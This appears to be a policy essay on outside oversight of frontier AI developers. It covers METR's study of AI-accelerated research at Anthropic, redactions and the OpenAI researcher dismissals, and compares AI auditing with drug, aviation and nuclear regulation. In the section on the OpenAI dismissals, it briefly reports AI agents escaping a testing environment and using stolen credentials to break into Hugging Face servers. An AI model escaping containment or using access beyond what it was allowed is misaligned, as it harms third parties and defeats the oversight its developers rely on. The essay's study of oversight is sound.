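In the most ambitious outside study of a developer so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because, if models help to build better models, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself and was not given access to them.

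METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The ratio would also overstate the change if Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow before October 2025.

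METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. Hiring and other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. The public has to rely on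 METR's word for this conclusion more than for most others.

According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and speeding up rival developers could be dangerous. But the redactions also protected its commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

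METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of the first articles about rofecoxib.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote privately that its central estimate was just below two, that this was more likely too high than too low, and that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Neither version was false, but the public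 one did not show how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the announcement. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it had too small a sample and badly framed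 questions.

METR's independence also had weak points. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs an invitation for its next study has some reason to soften its criticism, even if it is unpaid.

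The terms Anthropic announced in October for METR's continuing work give the company less control over publication. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. How much more the public learns will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories, since much of the evidence about how fast a company is improving its models could count as information about their design.

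### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

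On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

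ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, and gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

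OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

OpenAI has not explained publicly what the researchers shared or which policy they broke, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. A company that gives outside evaluators access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and breaking those rules could be a fair reason for dismissal even if the person meant well. But the researchers could be right about the effect on their colleagues, whatever the reason for the dismissals. METR can learn about an incident from OpenAI's staff only if they feel able to answer its questions, and employees now have to guess which answers might get them fired.

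## How closely does AI development resemble the three industries?

METR can study OpenAI's models only to the extent that the company and its staff cooperate. The FDA depends much less on voluntary cooperation, because a company seeking approval for a drug must submit every patient's record. Two groups of researchers have compared AI with older industries to work out who should check its safety and how much the public could rely on those checks.

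### Matching the auditor to the danger

Stein and colleagues examined eight American auditing regimes and one European regime to see when governments do the auditing themselves. They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, including the harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how much it cost to verify a firm's claims and how sensitive the information was. Company accounts and radio devices averaged 1.43, aircraft 2.43, and computer security at nuclear plants 2.66. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the scores were high.

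Stein's team used this pattern to recommend a three-step process for governments. A government should first ask whether an audit is critical, meaning that the danger is serious or poorly understood, the firm's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. If so, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If not, the government should look for whoever has the staff, skills and access to do it most efficiently, often a private firm. Finally, it should choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit those answers. For AI, the team recommends that government testers measure dangerous capabilities that require grey-box or white-box access, and that private auditors under public supervision run standard benchmarks and most audits of a company's management and security.

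This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the nine cases, the "life sciences" one is the approval of medical software and the nuclear one covers only computer security. None is a drug trial or a reactor licence. The researchers also could not give AI a single score, because the score depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Their range is 1.7 to 2.86, from slightly above financial auditing to higher than any of the nine industries.

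They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the regimes works. They assumed that a regime works when the auditor suits the risk, so the study describes what governments do, which may reflect politics or past scandals more than results. The FAA approved the 737 MAX despite heavy public involvement in aviation.

Their estimate of how many people a government would need is equally rough. They scaled the staff numbers in other regimes to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion a year. This gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation's staff of 1,800, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear computer security. They concluded that a large country would need hundreds of people, but they accept that an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

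### How much to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues looked for lessons in food testing, consumer products, aviation, computer security and financial auditing. Their lessons from aviation were the value of reporting near misses, the need to protect employees who raise concerns, and the danger of letting a manufacturer certify its own work, which they illustrate mainly with the Boeing 737 MAX. They also warn that an overseer without technical expertise ends up approving whatever it is given. The history of the MAX supports that warning better than the one about manufacturers certifying their own work.

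Arthur Andersen, the financial auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from Enron for audits and $27 million for consulting, so it had a great deal to lose by upsetting its client. An AI auditor with only a handful of possible clients could also be tempted to go easy on them.

Their main proposal is a scale of four assurance levels, which would show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

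| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to one system, some internal documents | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | Undisclosed models, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
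| 3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of that, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

According to a January 2026 estimate, level 2 audits could be ready within about six months, level 3 perhaps by early 2027 and level 4 perhaps by late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's autumn study of Anthropic was as long as a level 2 audit and included the staff interviews, but METR did not have the access to models that level 2 requires.

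The costs are rough guesses, but a basic level 2 audit would cost about a twentieth as much as a typical industry-funded phase 3 drug trial. The argument from cost is therefore much weaker for AI audits than for drug trials, though it remains strong for safety research that requires training large models.

### Outcomes, accidents and limits

A drug trial can count deaths, heart attacks or ulcers, and doctors agree that these matter. AI has no equivalent measures for most of the dangers that worry people. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, explains that rewording a test can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. It quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

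Even a clear score can be hard to interpret. Scholefield's team describes an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial would give AI an agreed outcome like those used for drugs, but only for one danger.

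AI safety research has no agreed outcomes to measure. Working out what to measure takes close contact with the models, which is a reason for developers to have large safety teams. But the lack of agreed outcomes also gives developers even more freedom than drug sponsors have to pick a flattering test, which is a reason for someone else to judge the results.

Aviation has records of how many aircraft crash and how many fly, so its crash rate can be calculated. AI has only lists of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database. Brundage and colleagues reviewed its latest 300 entries to check that their categories of risk covered the serious cases. Such lists can show what goes wrong but not how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how much their AI systems are used. This weakens the case for letting developers keep their records private, but it does not affect who should do the research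 once others can see those records.

Reactors have numerical limits based on experiments on materials, such as the maximum temperature of the fuel cladding. The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold for the computing used to train a model. EU law treats models above 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". Scholefield's team found proposals to start regulating anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. The threshold is for choosing which models to examine, and a model does not become dangerous by crossing it. Better algorithms also let developers build an equally capable model with less computing, so some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months, whereas the cladding limit has stood for about half a century.

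A developer cannot show that its model is safe by pointing to a limit that the model stays within, so an outside reviewer has no simple calculation to repeat. This makes independent checks harder. It also gives insiders an advantage, but only if they understand their models.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, doubt that AI developers always understand their own systems. Regulators already certify the knowledge of nuclear operators and some staff at drug manufacturers, but those people work with systems whose principles are well understood. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its billions of parameters in the same way. Developers may also understand less of their own work than they used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and the OpenAI researcher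 Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If models do more of the work, insiders will gain less tacit knowledge, which will weaken the best argument for leaving research to them. Insiders will still know which experiments failed and what the company tried next.

### Speed, numbers, law and copying

A pill contains the same drug years after its trial, but Brundage's team warns that an audit of AI may become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can change the model, its filters, its instructions or the tools it may use. The company may also be running versions, including internal ones, that the auditor never examined. This speed of change supports in-house research more than any other difference does, since only people who are there every day can test each change. Outsiders could keep up better if developers agreed to the team's proposals for a thorough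 review of the organisation once or twice a year, extra reviews after major changes, and constant automated checks on how the models behave.

The small number of AI developers favours independent safety research. Stein's team assumed about six leading developers, two of them with a quarter of the market each. A public laboratory could get to know them all, as the FAA knows the few companies that build airliners. But evaluators who offend one developer have few others to turn to.

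AI law is also much weaker than the law for drugs, airliners and reactors. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, and these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Disclosure is useful, but a drug company does thorough research and hands over unfavorable results largely because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. Without a similar rule for AI, drug trials are a weaker precedent for having AI developers do their own safety research.

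Liability for AI is also unsettled. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, says that developers face some liability for negligence, but that the harm could fall on large numbers of people who gain little from the product. Courts have not decided what reasonable care requires, and some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. This uncertainty weakens the argument that whoever is responsible for a failure should do the research, because nobody knows how much a developer would be liable for.

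AI differs most from reactors and aircraft in that a model can be copied. A reactor can't be sent to another laboratory for independent testing, but *Certified Safe* explains that a trained model is in effect a single computer file. A developer could give a public laboratory an exact copy on the day training finished. The manufacturer is therefore not the only one who can have the prototype, although an outside laboratory would still need enough computing power to run it.

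The ease of copying is also the best argument against sharing, because a thief with the file has everything the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to create. *Certified Safe* cites research by the policy institute RAND, which found that even heavy spending on security might not stop a well-resourced government from stealing a model. One compromise is a sealed computer that hides the model from the testers and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but Brundage's team reports that they used only small systems not in commercial use.

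Released models need no such precautions, since anyone with an account can repeat a developer's test. Oostrom mostly had to wait for drug patents to expire before different funders tested the same drugs, whereas researchers could look for a sponsorship effect in AI within weeks of a model's release. However, the data needed to do so are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 public results on 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of the 181 sets of results differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold.

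Those gaps may come from different test settings, so they do not show that developers favour their own models. It is often impossible to check because the settings are missing. In the 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had tested, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 17 per cent of them.

### Approval before release

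*Certified Safe* begins its case for approval with a drug disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, and a laboratory of the American Medical Association discovered that the product contained a chemical used in antifreeze. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

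The proposal follows the FAA more closely than the FDA. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and, if they were good enough, allow release under stated conditions.

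This would leave most of the research with the developer, as drug approval and aircraft certification do, but an outsider would now judge the results and could refuse approval.

AI testing is not yet good enough to make an approval system easy to run. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. It also expects problems with developers using unapproved models internally, a computing threshold that catches harmless models, and the cost to American companies. Internal use now looks especially worrying because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, recent high-profile incidents involved models that the companies had not released to the public. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, which is a good argument for requiring permission before training.

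A more basic disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". With today's tests, this choice might decide most cases in advance, because few models would fail if the government had to prove danger, and few highly capable ones would pass if the developer had to prove safety.

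None of the three state laws creates an AI regulator like the FDA. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because he thought it set strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for where people used it, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, though such requirements need not include approval before release.

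### Registering tests in advance

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a form of pre-registration for AI. Evaluators would register their goals, design and plan before running a test, and could change the plan later if they explained why. The argument comes partly from drug trials, since an AI developer, like a drug company, has reason to report only the tests on which its product did well, or to compare it only with weaker rivals. Carro's team found that the reports companies publish with new models justify their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity, and do not make clear whether the company ran others.

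Registration has hardly begun. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks included a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty in every record. This may partly reflect their sources, mostly leaderboards and other collections of results that might not include such links, but the practice is unlikely to be common.

Medical journals could require drug trials to be registered, but AI companies can publish on their own websites. Drug trials are also hard to hide because hospitals and patients know about them, whereas an AI developer can run a test privately a hundred times and register only the hundred-and-first. Registration would therefore do more to discipline outside evaluators and honest companies than to catch dishonest ones.

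A public plan might also let a developer train its model to pass. One way to avoid this is to keep the plan secret but publish a digital fingerprint of it, which would later show whether anyone had altered the plan. A grant proposal on Manifund, a site that funds small projects, describes a tool being built for this but says that almost nobody uses such a system yet.

### Accredited auditors

Legislation on private auditors has advanced further. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, one setting criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems and the other requiring a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the second bill covers. Those audits concern the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua, so they may reveal more about its procedures than about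 what its models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

Advocates of private audits often compare them with accounting. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms. If AI companies chose and paid their own auditors, however, the audits would share accounting's main weakness. Brundage and colleagues want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would oversee auditors much as the FAA oversees ODA units, although the auditors would not be the developer's employees.

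Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin's team notes that it checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. The team proposes that independent auditors working inside the company test that understanding by choosing a piece of research and questioning the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI. If they could not explain the research, work on it would stop until they could. Like the FAA, the auditors would judge the engineers more than the product. These audits might keep insiders' knowledge from fading, but they would not test whether the model was safe, and the auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation.

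### Shared and public laboratories

The 2008 scandal over contaminated baby milk in China made parents distrust Chinese brands in general for years. AI companies also share the damage when one of them fails, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that they should therefore invest jointly in testing. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent of EPRI, though its research fund started out far smaller than EPRI's budget.

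The Frontier Model Forum would differ from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) even with a bigger budget. Most American utilities did not compete for the same customers when they founded EPRI. The Forum's members build the models and compete directly, so they have more reason to keep their findings to themselves and less reason to look for faults in their own products. A closer counterpart to EPRI would pool money from the hospitals, banks and software firms that depend on AI, and perhaps from their insurers. It would probably study reliability well, as EPRI does, and neglect dangers that fall mainly on people who are not customers.

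Public laboratories already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has published its testing software and begun joint testing with its American counterpart. The EU, France, Singapore and Canada have bodies in a network that shares advice on testing, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

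The same team would still leave most auditing to private firms, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and because it does not want one institution to hold too much power. The FAA's unfilled posts support the staffing concern, though the NRC's research office is a more hopeful example.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how public laboratories might gain more authority. Companies would first share the results of their own tests. Independent bodies such as the institutes would then run their own, with access to the model and perhaps its weights, and regulators could eventually decide whether to allow a release. Scholefield's team would go further and give an international network of institutes the power to pause development.

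A vendor that will not answer the NRC's questions risks losing its approval. Britain's institute has no such power, so a developer that dislikes the institute's findings can usually release the model anyway.
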